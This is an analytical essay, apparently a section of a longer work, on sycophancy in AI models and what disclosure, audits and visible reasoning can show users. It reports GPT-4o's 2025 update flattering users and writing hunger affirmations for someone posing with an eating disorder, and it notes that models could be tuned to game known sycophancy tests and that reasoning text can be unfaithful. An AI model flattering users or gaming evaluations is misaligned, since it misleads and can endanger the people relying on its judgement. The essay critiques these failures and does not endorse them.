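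The sycophancy figures that developers have published help people compare models, but they are not enough to work out how much weight to give an assistant's agreement. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. Anthropic has included sycophancy scores in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. A user also needs to know how often the assistant agrees with people who are right, and a rate measured on deliberately provocative prompts may not apply to an ordinary discussion.

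Any published score can also become a target. O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, criticises school league tables that count exam passes as if every subject were equally hard, and had earlier warned that such tables give schools a reason to choose easier exams. A developer could similarly train an assistant to resist the particular phrases in a well-known sycophancy test. Testers can make this harder by keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly.

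### The GPT-4o update

A developer that discloses what it rewards in training can show users which way its assistant is likely to err. OpenAI disclosed this only after an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, had gone wrong. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, it released the update on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the model agreed with them excessively. In one exchange described in DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating their hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

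OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It admitted in its April explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that the model had become "overly flattering or agreeable" and that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and give them more control over ChatGPT's behaviour. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison said he had found this explanation "relatively thin" and welcomed the fuller one that followed in May.

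That later account, OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some conversations, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

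OpenAI had missed or discounted the problem at each stage of its review. Its offline evaluations, the tests it runs before real users try a model, did not detect the sycophancy. Users seemed to like the new version in trials that compared it with the old one. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead anyway, as Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* also reported.

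O'Neill's lecture on audit gives a reason why the user trials were weak evidence. She criticises people who infer that something is trustworthy from the fact that others trust it, as in the claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong. A thumbs-up is evidence that someone liked a reply, and if people like agreement, good ratings can be a symptom of sycophancy.

Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI afterwards concluded it should test for such behaviour problems as it would for any safety risk. The May account was unusually informative for other developers, who could check whether they were rewarding the same thing. It was less useful to someone deciding how much to believe ChatGPT. She would have learned that the update pushed the model towards agreeing with her, but not how often this happened in conversations like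 hers, and the account appeared only after OpenAI had withdrawn the update.

### Published principles and legal demands

OpenAI already had a published rule against sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update. Under the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases a question, and the assistant should not change its position solely to agree with the user. The updated model broke this rule within three months, so a developer's stated aims are weak evidence of how its assistant behaves.

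OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the foundation of these values as faithfulness to human intent, which means that models serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of it. Whether a model is sycophantic depends largely on how it applies this principle. For example, a writer who asks whether an essay works usually wants to know, even if she hopes to hear that it does.

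Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, directs Claude to avoid sycophancy and give honest opinions. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code they don't want to learn to write. Users can hold the company to these principles, but the principles don't include a figure that would help someone interpret a particular answer.

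Legal requirements have mostly concerned a simpler kind of disclosure. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Knowing this doesn't help a user judge whether the system's verdict follows her opinion. In December 2025, dozens of US state attorneys general went further in a letter to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies. They asked for independent audits for sycophantic and delusional outputs, and for the companies to notify users who had received potentially harmful ones. The letter was not legally binding, but notifying individual users would come closer to what the zoo critic needs.

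### Independent audit

A developer might choose whichever test makes its assistant look best. An outside auditor could guard against this by rerunning the developer's tests, adding new ones, and checking that the version tested is the one people use. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, argue that trust in AI should rest on properties that others can verify, including demonstrated competence.

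O'Neill says that managers and regulators use the evidence from an audit to hold an institution to account, while the public uses it to decide whom to trust. Evidence that serves the first purpose may be useless for the second. Her example is medical consent forms so complicated that patients sign them without understanding them. The signature protects the hospital, but the patient might have trusted the doctor more after a short and honest explanation.

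An auditor's report on an assistant could fail users in the same way. Two hundred pages of test results might satisfy a regulator and still leave the zoo critic unable to judge a reply. It would be much more useful for her to know that when people liked their own flawed essays, the assistant approved of three quarters of them. She would still have to trust the auditor, but O'Neill accepts that some trust is always necessary because no system of checks gives a complete guarantee.

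### Visible reasoning

Some assistants write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This helps a model work through a problem, but the text doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, so it may not reveal whether the user's opinion influenced it. Users often see only a summary, sometimes written by a smaller model, or a label such as "analysing".

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) that an assistant's visible reasoning can encourage people to defer to it without good grounds. The text resembles a person thinking, so users may see the assistant as something that could judge a question for them. Since we don't defer to everyone who thinks, they argue that people defer when they also believe the assistant is better informed or more intelligent than they are.

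The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no new experiment, but it cites suggestive evidence. In a study of clinicians, some participants who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts commented that the model must know something they didn't. In other research the paper cites, explanations raised trust even when their content was random. A user might still accept a wrong answer after reading an accurate account of how the model reached it.

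An assistant's visible reasoning can give a user good reason to suspect sycophancy, but much weaker reason to rule it out. Suppose the reasoning mentions wanting to match her view in 20% of the replies that her view influenced and 1% of the replies it didn't. Seeing such a remark raises the odds that her view influenced the reply twentyfold, while seeing none lowers them by only about a fifth. These rates are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever most sycophantic replies leave no trace in the reasoning.

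Lack and colleagues recommend actively discouraging people from asking models to give reasons for their outputs, which goes too far for intellectual discussion. The zoo critic may ask for reasons because she wants arguments about zoos, and she can check an argument whether or not it produced the assistant's verdict. The warning does apply when she treats the reasons as a report of what happened inside the model, or takes their fluency as a sign that the verdict is sound.

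### What disclosure cannot repair

Even perfect disclosure would not make an echo informative. Suppose the zoo critic's initial view has a 50% chance of being right, and she adopts whichever verdict the assistant gives. With π at 0.6, the assistant echoes her view 60% of the time and otherwise judges on the merits, with an 80% chance of being right. She ends up right 62% of the time (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 80%).

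| | Her average confidence in the verdict | How often the verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| π is 0.6, but she thinks it is 0 | 80% | 62% |
| π is 0.6, and she knows it | 62% | 62% |
| π is 0, and she knows it | 80% | 80% |

Telling the user the value of π removes 18 points of unjustified confidence but doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. The developer has to lower π to improve their accuracy.

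If the assistant only shifts its answers partway toward the user's opinion, disclosing the size of the shift can let her recover the original estimate. A notice on an answer can also show her when the verdict merely repeats her opinion, so that she knows to look elsewhere. The notice could also include the verdict the assistant gives when nobody states an opinion, which would make her right 80% of the time. But the developer would then be supplying the independent judgement that the original reply lacked, in effect giving her a less sycophantic assistant.

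Warranted trust in an assistant requires its maker both to reduce sycophancy and to publish evidence of the reduction. After the GPT-4o episode, a user had good reason to doubt ChatGPT's praise. If OpenAI had fully repaired the model but published no evidence of it, the praise would have deserved more trust than she had reason to give it. O'Neill describes this problem in professional life, where some systems of accountability may improve people's work without giving the public usable evidence of the improvement.

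### Users who want agreement

Some people want an assistant that agrees with them, and a developer that refuses to provide one may seem paternalistic. Several people interviewed by Shi and colleagues recognised flattery and chose it anyway. An adult who likes hearing that zoos are indefensible isn't obviously harming anyone, and may resent a company for deciding she should hear the other side.

This objection applies mainly to removing agreement altogether and has little force against disclosure. O'Neill argues that informed consent matters because it shows that a transaction did not rest on deception or coercion. By that standard, a user who switches on a clearly labeled agreeable mode has a much better claim to have chosen agreement than one who believes she is getting an honest verdict.

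People who want agreement may want different things. Some want warmth, which an assistant can provide without changing its conclusion. In the experiment by Sun and Wang, 13 participants appreciated an assistant that acknowledged their view and still offered others. People may also want approval because they think they have earned it. A writer who enjoys hearing that her essay is excellent would probably enjoy it less if she knew that the assistant said so to everyone, and she would learn this from the label on an agreeable mode. So she partly wants an honest judgement that happens to be favourable.

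The user's choice can also affect other people. Someone who asks for support in a quarrel may treat a friend unfairly as a result, and colleagues may assume that an opinion was carefully considered when an assistant merely echoed it. These are reasons to make honest judgement the default and to keep agreement from carrying over into later conversations without the user's knowledge, but not to forbid agreement altogether. A student who has to argue against zoos in a debate can reasonably ask an assistant to take her side throughout, and since she knows that it will, its support shouldn't change what she believes.

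It is harder to know what to offer someone who is becoming unwell and chooses the agreeable mode because everyone else has started to doubt them. They would have consented to it, and the label would be accurate, but it might not protect them. Torres continued to spiral after he suspected his chatbot of sycophancy.
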